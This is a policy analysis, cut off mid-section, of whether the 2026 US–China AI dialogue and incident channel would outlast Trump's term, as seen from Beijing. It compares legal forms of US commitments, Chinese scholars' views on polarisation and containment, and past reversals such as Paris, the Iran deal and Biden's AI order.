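# Whether American AI commitments will outlast an administration, as judged from Beijing

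## How American commitments are made and ended, and what Washington has agreed with Beijing on AI

At a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and to open a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Donald Trump made the agreement for the United States. His term ends on 20 January 2029, a little under twenty-eight months after the summit, and the Constitution bars him from a third term. His successor can keep the dialogue and the direct line, rename them, leave them without staff or drop them.

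If officials in Beijing expect the next American president to abandon a commitment, they have reason to offer in return only what they could accept losing by then, which probably means meetings and telephone contacts rather than limits on what Chinese laboratories may train. A commitment's durability is how likely it is to stay in force and be honoured by officials, especially across a turnover (the replacement of one administration by another). American commitments vary considerably in durability. Their legal form explains part of the difference, though less than one might think.

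### The legal forms

| Form | Who makes it | Who can end it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president, with the consent of two thirds of the Senate | In practice, the president alone | After the notice period in the text, often six months or a year |
| Executive agreement with Congress | The president, with a majority in both houses | Usually the president; Congress must repeal any law that carries it out | After the notice period, often six months |
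| Executive agreement without Congress | The president, or an official acting for the president | The president | After the notice period, if the text has one |
| Political commitment | The president or a senior official | The president, or officials who stop acting on it | At once |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress and the president, or two thirds of each house over a veto | Congress, by a new statute; a court; an expiry date in the text | Months to years |
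| Agency rule | A department or agency, using powers from Congress | The same agency; a court; Congress | A year or more for most rules, days for export controls |
| Executive order | The president | The president | The same day |

A treaty is the hardest of these commitments to make. Two thirds of the senators present must consent, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so a treaty with China would need votes from both. The Constitution has no provision on ending treaties, and presidents have done it on their own authority. The decision that did most to settle this practice came in December 1978, when Jimmy Carter gave a year's notice that he was ending the defence treaty with Taiwan, as one of the conditions for diplomatic relations with the People's Republic. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the suit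 without deciding who holds the power. Later presidents have taken that as permission to end treaties themselves. Congress has since tried to prevent this for one treaty, NATO's, with a law of December 2023 that forbids a president to leave without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress.

Executive agreements bind the United States in international law just as treaties do, but they do not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress authorises or approves some of them by ordinary majorities. The trade agreement with Mexico and Canada is one example, and any of the three countries can leave it on six months' notice. The president, or somebody with the president's authority, signs the others without a vote in Congress.

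A political commitment is not legally binding, whether it is a long signed text or a pair of press releases, so a government can end it without notice. A dialogue can even end without a decision, if no official schedules the next session.

The remaining forms belong to domestic law, but they matter to a foreign government because an administration uses them to carry out its promises or take them back. A new president can revoke a predecessor's executive order by signing another, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. Most agency rules are slower to undo because the agency has to publish a proposal, take comments and then defend the result in court. Export controls, which require a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, are an important exception. Congress exempted them from most of that procedure in 2018, so the Commerce Department can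 publish a new rule and enforce it almost immediately.

So a statute is the only one of the seven forms that a new president cannot undo without votes in Congress. A treaty or a binding agreement still has some value, because its notice period delays withdrawal and gives opponents time to organise. A president who ignores that period faces the embarrassment of being accused of breach. Statutes also carry a risk for a Chinese negotiator, because Congress can lock in a restriction on China as firmly as a promise to it.

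### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI under Joe Biden. When Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting a "red phone" for AI emergencies, according to the press report *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four attendees recalled in the same report that a large American team arrived with high hopes but quickly lost them because the Chinese side dismissed runaway AI as an academic worry.

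Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames a mismatch. The Americans had brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese had brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, draw the practical lesson that each delegation should pair senior officials with real technical experts. Outcomes were "modest", in the word of Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). (Singer, Sandia, and MacCarthy and Schonander all write from American institutions. A Chinese delegate might tell the story differently.)

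No second round followed for more than two years. The talks had stalled before the administration changed, so they are a poor example of an American commitment ending with an administration. Biden stayed in office for eight months after Geneva without a second session, though he and Xi agreed on a statement about human control of nuclear weapons that November. Turnover may well have lengthened the gap. In January 2026 Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, was still calling at Davos for the two governments to revive the dialogue, as the newsletter aisafetychina reported. But the emergency line that Xi discussed with a Democrat in 2023 came back under a Republican in 2026, which is a small piece of evidence that an idea can outlast the administration that first took it up.

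The dialogue on AI between the two governments came back in stages, over three summits in one year. Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president in nine years, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. President Donald Trump's Visit to China* (2026). The two governments agreed there to hold talks on AI. A ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, disclosed the agreement on 19 May when asked at a briefing, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

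The larger product of that summit was the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", which The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) says is to rest on fairness and reciprocity. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they meant different things by stability, with Washington advertising deals and Beijing a doctrine. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said the new relationship would guide ties for the next three years and beyond, according to the news item *Beijing says US and China to strengthen communication and coordination* (2026). Three years from May 2026 runs to May 2029, four months into the next presidency. Chinese diplomats were at least willing to write a formula that extends past Trump's term, although writing it required no concession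 from them.

Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side in the AI talks. It also reported that China would spend about a month consulting internally on which ministries should take part, and that it wanted technical rather than political exchanges. The job went to the trade negotiators. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent held what the Commerce Ministry called a first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of trade consultations, in New York, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Bessent told CNBC that he hoped to start on protocols for the main dangers, including runaway AI agents and non-state hackers, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. The trade talks are themselves on a short timetable. The same two teams manage a tariff truce that was due to expire on 10 November, and in September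 the presidents extended it by only two months.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September. It produced no joint signed document on AI. Each government published its own list of results, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two passages side by side. They match closely. Both have a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and both have a channel for incidents. The differences are small, but some could matter to a successor looking for a way out:

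- The American text has a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology; the Chinese text has an "AI Dialogue". The White House went further and announced that the two sides had agreed to use the new name, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported. Chinese officials went on writing 人工智能, the ordinary word for artificial intelligence.
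- In the American version the two countries have already "established" the dialogue. In the Chinese version they agree on establishing it.
- The next exchange was to take place "by November 2026" for the White House and "in November 2026" for the Chinese State Council.

The naming is mostly vanity, but it ties the American half of the arrangement to one man's taste, and a later administration could argue that "super intelligence" covers only systems well beyond those now in use. More seriously, neither passage defines an incident, sets a duration or gives a procedure for leaving. The full Chinese list, Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), puts AI seventh of eight points, between drug enforcement and a pair of pandas for the Atlanta zoo.

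In a speech in New York on 10 November, before the third summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, and described the channel as a way to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails for fear of losing the American lead. A week after the speech, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

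Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Chinese and American accounts of the meeting differ. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Xinhua attributes these remarks to Xi alone. The only thing it says the two sides "agreed" to do was draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, and it does not mention military uses of AI. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, and he counted this among the main achievements of the trip, as Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

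Bessent's wording changed during the interview. He first said humans would take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", then in "major military actions", and finally in launching a major military operation. A weapon that picks its own targets mid-battle would violate the first version but might well comply with the last. Governments often leave things out of such accounts, so Xinhua's omission is not a denial. Still, a president who wanted to hold Xi to the understanding in 2029 would find little in the Chinese account to cite.

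The September texts contain one obligation with a date, the November round, and it is unclear whether the two governments met it. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet again on AI in Shenzhen, and in his November speech he said that the summit would advance the dialogue. Yet neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor the Reuters report of his interview afterwards mentions a session of the dialogue. On 24 November, the caption to an opinion article, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still gave November as the date of the next round and did not say that it had happened. Perhaps Bessent and He discussed AI on the margins of the summit and both governments will count that. In September the Commerce Ministry called a conversation inside a trade round the first dialogue, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported it by 21 September.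 If a comparable exchange took place in November, it received much less publicity. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The Geneva talks, the May agreement to talk, the dialogue and the incident channel all belong in the table's row for political commitments. So does the understanding on military AI, though it is the weakest kind, a spoken commitment that only one side has described in public. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis*, as the Washington summit closed, that it had ended without a formal AI agreement, and the lists that the two governments published afterwards do not include one. The chip controls belong in the row for agency rules. They are not a promise to China, and the Commerce Department tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

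The incident channel is less formal than the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, to which people have compared it. The hotline began with a memorandum that both governments signed in June 1963, with an annex on the circuits and the machines at each end, and Washington treats that memorandum as a binding executive agreement. Even the American and Chinese militaries promised more in September than the AI negotiators did, because they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications soon.

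Neither government has given up a chip, a model or a secret under the AI commitments of 2026. A new president could end them quickly, and China would lose only some meetings. Whether they survive will therefore be weak evidence about what would happen to an agreement that required real sacrifices.

### Who "Beijing" is

Few people would have to make such sacrifices. Xi and the small group around him make the decisions, and the ministries carry them out. The Foreign Ministry says that the diplomats act with the authorisation of the two presidents and that the trade teams act on the presidents' instructions. He Lifeng, who handles AI through the trade talks, is thus the official closest to the subject whose dealings are partly visible. Ambassadors and spokesmen are less directly involved. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington,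 spoke at the same New York dinner as Bessent, where he urged both sides to carry out what the presidents had agreed and quoted the saying that the future is bright and the road is winding. Such remarks are a reliable record of the official position but much less useful as evidence of what officials privately expect from the next American president, since no ambassador would gain by announcing that he thought the agreement would lapse.

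State media carry the official line to different audiences. Xinhua issues the authoritative texts, while editorials have more room for complaint. A week before Shenzhen, China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused the United States of contradicting its words with its deeds by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. This charge concerns the conduct of a single administration and does not depend on a change of president.

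Scholars discuss durability most freely. Some work in government institutes, above all the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which reports to the State Council. Others hold university posts, and a few are former officials, such as the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. Their views are not policy, as aisafetychina cautions, but they help shape the domestic debate. They also meet Americans. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes a semi-official session in Beijing in August between Chinese agencies and think tanks and an American side that included the Asia Society. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy runs an unofficial series on AI and security. Its director, Da Wei, and Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, attended the thirteenth round in Dubai in November 2025, by which time the two governments had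 held only one round of their own. Participants in Dubai worked on a scheme for grading AI risks and on what each side means by "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

What Chinese scholars say depends heavily on their audience. Two days after the Washington summit, China Media Group's state radio report *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026) carried comments from Diao Daming of Renmin University, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University and Yuan Zheng of the Academy. All three praised the results, and none discussed what a different president might do with them. Diao came closest to the problem of burdensome promises when he explained that "reciprocity" means one side may not enjoy all the rights while the other carries all the duties. That same weekend, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told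 the Associated Press that the working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", as quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). His remark reflects some worry about durability, but one hopeful comment to a foreign wire service is weak evidence of official thinking.

Columnists and outside contributors are the furthest removed from decision-making. In November, Caixin, a commercial financial news group in Beijing, published an article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposing that the two governments next take up what developers must do before they release a system. Such an article can show which ideas editors in China are willing to print, but not that anyone in the leadership shares them.

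## The view that American pledges last only until the next election

Some of the best-known Chinese scholars of the United States think American policy towards China is unreliable because the two parties keep undoing each other's work. On this view, an American pledge on AI lasts only until the other party wins the White House, even if the president who made it was sincere. The reasoning has little to do with AI, and several American scholars apply it to their own country.

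### The Chinese complaint

Da Wei, whose centre at Tsinghua runs the unofficial AI talks, made a version of this argument in 2024, in a group of commentaries for the journal *International Economic Review*. He described two rival American outlooks, one named after Trump and the other after Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. He argued that American strategy towards China will remain uncertain and relations will suffer as long as the two "continue to oppose one another", in the translation that opens Sinification's *Da Wei and Wang Jisi on US-China Relations*. Wang Jisi of Peking University, in the same group of commentaries, also treated polarisation as a main cause of instability.

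People who hold this view worry more about American unpredictability than hostility. *Can China and the United States Cooperate Under Trump 2.0?* (Rust, 2025) recounts interviews in which a Chinese expert said before the 2024 election that a Democratic administration would be preferable. Others in China hoped Trump would be readier to make deals, but this expert valued the Democrats' steadiness more.

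Climate policy is the usual example. Liu Yuanling, an assistant researcher at the Institute of American Studies of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wrote in January 2026 that American conduct on climate was "eroding the trust and confidence" that cooperation needs (*Braced for impact*, China Daily). Ranaraja (2026), writing for the state broadcaster CGTN, traced the second American exit from the Paris Agreement to the country's "deep political divide" (*A second US withdrawal from Paris Climate Agreement would set back global efforts*).

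Chinese officials accuse Washington of bad faith more bluntly, but they seldom mention elections, which the Foreign Ministry treats as an internal American affair. Their stock phrases are 言而无信, to give one's word and not keep it, and 出尔反尔, to go back on what one has said. In June 2019 the State Council's white paper on the trade talks used the second phrase in the title of a chapter about American conduct. A year earlier, the White House had announced that tariffs on Chinese goods would go ahead, ten days after the two governments issued a joint statement on settling the dispute. Hua Chunying, then a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, responded that every such about-face squanders a country's credibility.

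Trump was president both when his officials agreed to that statement and when the White House announced the tariffs. The white paper also concerns a single administration. So the best-documented official complaint fits poorly with the view that American pledges last until the next election. These promises did not last even that long, which should worry an American negotiator more.

The official remark closest to the scholars' argument is about the Paris climate agreement. In April 2021, two months after the United States rejoined under Biden, the spokesman Zhao Lijian said Washington came and went as it pleased. He said its return was no glorious comeback and compared it to a truant going back to class.

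On AI itself, the complaint is usually about people around the president. People's Daily Online (2026) objected in June that, despite the two leaders' consensus on AI, some American institutions, companies and political figures were "deliberately erecting barriers to cooperation". Su Liuqiang of the Shanghai Institutes of International Studies made a similar point about investment a month earlier, in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026). Su wrote that Trump may personally welcome Chinese money, but that American politics makes any promise about it hard to carry out. Bian Qingzu, a research fellow at the China Foundation for International Studies, regards Trump's own friendliness as "a tactical adjustment", made partly to avoid economic trouble before the congressional elections of November 2026, in *Through the Lens of U.S.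 Midterm Elections* (2026).

None of these speakers says that China will therefore offer less in an AI agreement. Amanda Hsiao, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, makes that link most clearly, in the same collection as Su's essay. She wrote before the May summit that Beijing saw in Trump a chance to change American policy on technology and Taiwan, but was unlikely to offer enough to achieve this because it expected Washington to return to competition eventually. On Taiwan, the reason she gave was "concerns over the durability of America's stance".

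Hsiao's account is an outsider's reading of Beijing that cites no named official, and it concerns Taiwan and chips. Chinese writing on the AI dialogue has been less gloomy. In May, AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collected the views of experts who debated which risks to discuss and on what terms, without bringing up the 2028 election. Xiao Qian, Da's deputy at Tsinghua, called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and wanted narrow projects because the two countries' interests overlap only in places.

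### Why an election would end a pledge

Put together from its Chinese and American versions, the argument runs:

1. The two American parties disagree about foreign policy, and dislike each other enough that a new president gains politically by undoing a predecessor's work.
2. Because the parties are so divided, presidents cannot get two thirds of the Senate, so they commit the country on their own authority, in forms that a successor can end alone.
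3. The presidency passes regularly from one party to the other.
4. Therefore a president's pledge is likely to last only until the other party takes office.

Kenneth Schultz, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Washington Quarterly* that polarisation makes it harder for the United States to make commitments "to both allies and adversaries", as the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, summarises it, because policy swings so far when a new party takes office. William Burns, a career diplomat who had helped open the secret talks with Iran and later ran the CIA, wrote more bluntly in a 2020 essay for the Carnegie Endowment that American "commitments expire at the end of each administration".

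The mechanism is set out most fully by Rachel Myrick, a political scientist at Duke University. Political scientists used to think that democracies kept their promises better than autocracies, partly because a legislature that has approved an agreement makes it hard to abandon. Myrick (2021), in *America Is Back—but for How Long?*, argues that polarisation removes this advantage. Presidents who expect the other party to block a treaty avoid Congress altogether, and what Congress never approved is easier to undo. (Her title comes from Biden, who said that foreign leaders kept asking him the question.)

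Before the 2024 election, Myrick asked 4,000 Americans to react to an imaginary crisis with a foreign adversary, half with Kamala Harris as president and half with Trump. *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (Myrick 2026) reports that people tended to approve of what their own party's president did and to disapprove of the same policy from the other party's president. The experiment was about crises, not agreements, but it suggests that a president who abandons a rival's deal would lose few supporters over it.

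Recent history also supports the argument, because every change of president since January 1993 has brought a change of party.

Still, the premises show only that a new president would have a motive and the means to act, not that the president will act. They also have much less force if a Republican succeeds Trump in January 2029, because that president would gain little by attacking Trump's work. The premise about polarisation is weakest when applied to an AI agreement. Myrick points out that American foreign policy is less polarised than domestic policy, and than foreign policy in South Korea, Taiwan or Israel. She lists investment in economic and technological competition between great powers among the areas where the parties still agree.

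This does not fit well with the Chinese version. According to csloh's summary in *An Analysis of America's Strategy and Prospects for US-China Relations*, the 2024 commentaries blame instability partly on the lack of a bipartisan consensus on China. If the parties do mostly agree about competing with China, an AI agreement could still fail after an election, but not because of polarisation.

The American one-China policy is a large counterexample to this view. In 1979 the United States recognised the People's Republic as the sole legal government of China and limited itself to unofficial ties with Taiwan. No American pledge matters more to Beijing, and it has outlasted seven changes of party in the White House even though it rests on joint communiqués that the Senate never approved. Rust notes that Secretary of State Marco Rubio reaffirmed the policy in January 2025. One of the experts Rust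 met in Beijing complained that Washington had been gradually diluting the commitment in recent years, which can happen under any president.

### The reversals Chinese writers point to

| Commitment | How the United States made it | How a president undid it |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases | Signed November 1998; never sent to the Senate | George W. Bush's letter to senators, March 2001 |
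| Iran nuclear agreement | Political commitment, July 2015 | Trump's presidential memorandum, 8 May 2018 |
| Paris Agreement | Executive agreement without Congress, accepted by Obama in September 2016 | Trump's announcement, June 2017; exit on 4 November 2020 |
| Paris Agreement, second time | Biden's signature, 20 January 2021; member again from 19 February | Trump's executive order, 20 January 2025; exit on 27 January 2026 |
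| UN climate convention | Treaty, with the Senate's consent in 1992 | Trump's presidential memorandum, 7 January 2026 |
| Order on safe AI | Biden's executive order, 30 October 2023 | Trump's executive order, 20 January 2025 |

Kyoto is a poor example of polarisation because both parties in the Senate opposed its terms. In July 1997, before negotiators had finished the text, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries, of which China was the largest. Bill Clinton's government signed the protocol anyway. Kyoto shows that an American signature can mean very little when the Senate has already made its opposition plain, whichever party holds the presidency.

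The Paris Agreement fits this view much better. Obama and Xi presented their countries' acceptances together in Hangzhou on 3 September 2016, two months before an American election, so China was as closely involved in this commitment as any country could be. Trump announced the American withdrawal nine months after the Hangzhou ceremony. The agreement's rules delayed the exit until the day after the 2020 election, which he lost, and the United States rejoined 107 days later. CCTV News' *联合国称美国将于2026年1月27日正式退出《巴黎协定》* (2025) reported to Chinese readers that the United States had joined or left three times in under eight years, and identified Trump as a Republican and Biden as a Democrat when listing the dates.

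Changes of administration ended the US commitment to the Paris Agreement but also restored it. According to HKUST's *US retreat from Paris Agreement comes at a steep cost*, the short absence allowed Biden a quick reset that included renewed climate diplomacy with Beijing. A pledge that lapses for four years and then returns has some value, at least when the other side can wait, but less when it must act in the meantime.

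China's official response to the second exit was mild. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said only that China was concerned. A year later, Trump went further and directed the government to leave 66 international bodies and treaties, including the UN climate convention, according to WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). In the China Daily article *Reference model for practical approach to climate action*, Hou (2026) quoted the White House's reason, that these bodies "no longer serve American interests", and replied that many were vital to humanity's shared future.

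No country had left the convention before, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *The Global Fallout From America's Climate Retreat* (2026). A Republican president had signed it and the Senate had approved it as a full treaty, the most secure kind of international agreement the United States makes, yet one president still ordered an exit. But American membership had by then lasted 33 years, through five changes of party and Trump's own first term, much longer than "until the next election" suggests. This exit may be harder to reverse than the two from the Paris Agreement. Only members of the convention can belong to that agreement, so a later president would have to rejoin both to return.

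### The Iran agreement

The American exit from the Iran agreement should trouble a Chinese negotiator more than any other case. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. China was a party, along with the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union, and it led the redesign of Iran's Arak reactor jointly with the Americans. All three premises held in this case, because the agreement sharply divided the American parties, Obama made it as an unsigned political commitment, and a Republican then won the presidency.

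In March 2015, during the nuclear talks, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that a deal without approval from Congress would be "a mere executive agreement" that the next president could revoke. Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, replied that the letter undermined the credibility of thousands of such agreements with other governments, as Myrick recounts. Some in Obama's White House had at first expected moderate Republicans to support a deal, but Obama concluded it without bipartisan support.

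By the time Trump left the nuclear deal in May 2018, Iran had shipped almost all its enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of the Arak reactor with concrete. UN inspectors had repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the limits. Iran could rebuild its uranium stock, and began to in 2019, but it could not get the old core back. If Chinese laboratories delayed a model under an AI agreement, or showed foreign inspectors how it worked, they would likewise be unable to recover the lost time or secrecy when the agreement ended.

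China publicly blamed Washington for the crisis. In July 2019, Geng Shuang, then a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said American "maximum pressure" on Iran was the root cause.

It is hard to prove that polarisation killed the agreement. Myrick asks, as thought experiments, whether a less divided Congress might have backed some version of it, and whether that version would have lasted and perhaps prevented the later war between the United States and Iran. She is wary of claiming a direct link to the war. An agreement acceptable to both American parties might have demanded more than Iran would give. The senators' letter is firmer evidence, because it shows that a foreign government can sometimes foresee a reversal from what the opposition says during the talks.

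### Biden's order on AI

Biden signed his executive order on AI two weeks before he met Xi at Woodside. It required any developer training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the model's security and the results of safety tests. Nearly every model then in existence fell below that threshold. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The order also directed agencies to develop guidance for testing AI and rules for the government's own use of it. Robusto, in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, called it the cornerstone of Biden's AI policy.

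Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety within hours of returning to office, as he had promised in his campaign, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025). The order's reporting requirement lapsed. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports regular but never finalized it.

Much else outlived the order. Agencies had already completed many of the reports and recommendations Biden had asked for, and an official of the Business Software Alliance told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that these would probably stay unless agencies replaced them. A second order from Trump, on 23 January, told officials to look for anything done under Biden's order that stood in the way of his own policy. In April the White House budget office then replaced Biden's rules on how agencies use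 AI with two memoranda of its own. These kept part of the earlier framework for managing risk, as Lu and Cai (2025), in *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, point out. (Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue, of Tongji University in Shanghai, credit the revocation itself to the January 23 order, which came three days after it.)

The AI Safety Institute survived under another name. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023 to test advanced models, and in August 2024 it reached voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to examine their models before release. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre kept the voluntary testing but also began assessing foreign systems for security risks, and that September it published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory. Any Chinese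 official who had hoped to compare safety tests with the institute would now deal with a body that treats Chinese models as a possible threat.

Biden's order was domestic policy and promised China nothing, so Trump broke no promise to China by revoking it. Unlike the withdrawals from Paris and the Iran agreement, the revocation cannot show that Washington breaks its word to other governments.

An American promise to Beijing could depend on domestic rules that a new president can revoke. Suppose the two governments agreed to tell each other about very large training runs. The American side could report only what its own companies had to disclose, and between October 2023 and January 2025 that duty rested on an executive order that the next president revoked. If the promise relied on a similar order, revoking that order could make the promise fail without either government withdrawing from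 the agreement.

The revocation is weaker evidence about intentions. Lu and Cai note that the 2024 Republican platform attacked Biden's order, and conclude that AI regulation had become part of the parties' ideological conflict. That seems right for 2024 and early 2025. But Xiao (2026) observes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that in June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security that emphasised evaluating the most advanced models. Anyone in Beijing who concluded from the revocation that Trump would leave frontier AI alone would have been wrong within a year and a half. Xiao also finds contradictions in both governments' policies, and criticises Beijing for not having set out a clear agenda of its own.

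Lu and Cai's explanation is more useful than the simple view that American pledges last only until the next election. They describe a "selective inheritance", in which Trump's second administration kept whatever helped the United States compete and weakened or dropped whatever it saw as an obstacle to development. They were writing about domestic policy, but if the pattern also holds for international agreements, the American promises most at risk after an election are those that restrain American companies. China would want those promises in return for restraining its own companies.

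Chinese scholars have one more directly relevant example, the official China–U.S. AI dialogue. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the dialogue has been at a standstill since Trump's inauguration, after which the planned second round "was never placed on the agenda". However, the talks had already stalled under Biden.

The statement that Biden and Xi made in November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons has proved more durable. In a May 2026 essay for the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's security centre still described it as a principle that both countries had affirmed, and proposed extending it to other nuclear powers. On the simple version of the view, it should have lapsed at once, because it was only a political commitment made by a president whose party had just lost the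 election. It probably helped that the statement restrained no company and required neither military to give up anything it was known to want.

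## The view that both parties will keep restricting China

Other Chinese commentators think American elections matter much less, because they believe Democrats and Republicans both want to contain China, slowing its rise by keeping technology and markets from it. On this view, a pledge on AI is in danger from the day a president makes it, because the same president can continue the dialogue while using new restrictions to take away whatever China hoped to gain from better relations.

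American officials of both parties reject the word "containment" and describe the chip controls as narrow measures to protect national security.

### The case that elections matter little

Before the Washington summit, Chen Xia, a columnist based in Shandong province, expected the AI talks to produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American compromise on export controls, according to Asia Times (2026). Like Bian Qingzu, he saw Trump's friendliness as a manoeuvre before the elections of 3 November, and he predicted that containment would become more obvious after the vote.

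The September texts contained little more than Chen expected, and the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls thirteen days after the vote. But the election may not explain the timing, since Washington had already imposed new restrictions on Chinese AI companies in October. Commerce was also under pressure over reports that it had failed to stop the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, as Reuters noted in The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

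In *Could a Democratic Mid-Term Win Upset the China-US Detente?* (2026), published in The Diplomat in June, Li Chenyao argues that Democrats would be no gentler toward China. Li says they have no China strategy of their own and fear that Republicans will call them weak, so they have joined "a race toward ever-stricter postures". Li calls the result "hollow hawkishness", because restriction becomes an end in itself. But Li still expects elections to matter, and predicts that a Democratic victory would make American policy "dangerously volatile". That is closer to Da Wei's complaint about unpredictability than to a theory of steady containment.

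Democrats then won both houses of Congress, and two state publications predicted that little would change. China Daily's *Major changes in US foreign policy 'unlikely'* (2026) relied mostly on American analysts, one of whom pointed out that Trump keeps his veto and broad executive powers. Those powers are a good reason to expect continuity until January 2029, but they are not evidence that the parties agree. Beijing Review's *The blue wave that changed little* (2026), by Dana Burton, comes closer to the bipartisan argument and describes the result as the "same song". But its main evidence is that the Democratic leaders in Congress support Israel, and its passage on China is headed "Open questions".

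Observers made the same forecast before earlier midterm elections. Wu reported in *Will the US change its China policy* that observers warned Beijing in 2018 that it would be "wishful thinking" to expect a softer policy if Democrats won. Four years later, with Biden in office and Republicans expected to gain, Han reported that the vote was unlikely to change the main direction of American policy. Both forecasts held up, but they were fairly safe because a midterm election leaves the president in place.

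The view holds up reasonably well against a harder test, a change of president. Biden kept Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods and his sanctions on Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Trump then kept most of Biden's chip controls for at least the first ten months of his second term.

American sources also suggest that the parties agree. Congress held 47 per cent more hearings on China in 2025 than in 2024, and nearly a quarter of them dealt with technology or cybersecurity, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. The consultancy attributes this emphasis to a bipartisan consensus on technological competition. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favours a less interventionist foreign policy, complains that Democrats seem unwilling to break with Biden's hawkish line. It quotes Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, warning Trump to "remember who Xi Jinping is" before signing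 any deals.

But agreement in Congress does not settle policy. Members introduced 67 bills on China in the first half of 2026, according to the *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief* from ICAS, a Washington think tank that studies US-China relations. The brief also found that Congress, which had pushed administrations towards new restrictions for much of the past decade, had become more reactive because Trump was leading on China policy. If a president can do this against the mood of both parties, policy depends a good deal on who is president.

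### The chip rules in order

Chip policy is the best test of the bipartisan view, because access to advanced chips is what China has most wanted from Washington on AI. In the table, "between" means that a president changed his predecessor's rule or permission, and "within" means that an administration changed or added to its own policy.

| Date | What the US government did | President | Direction | Between or within |
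|---|---|---|---|---|
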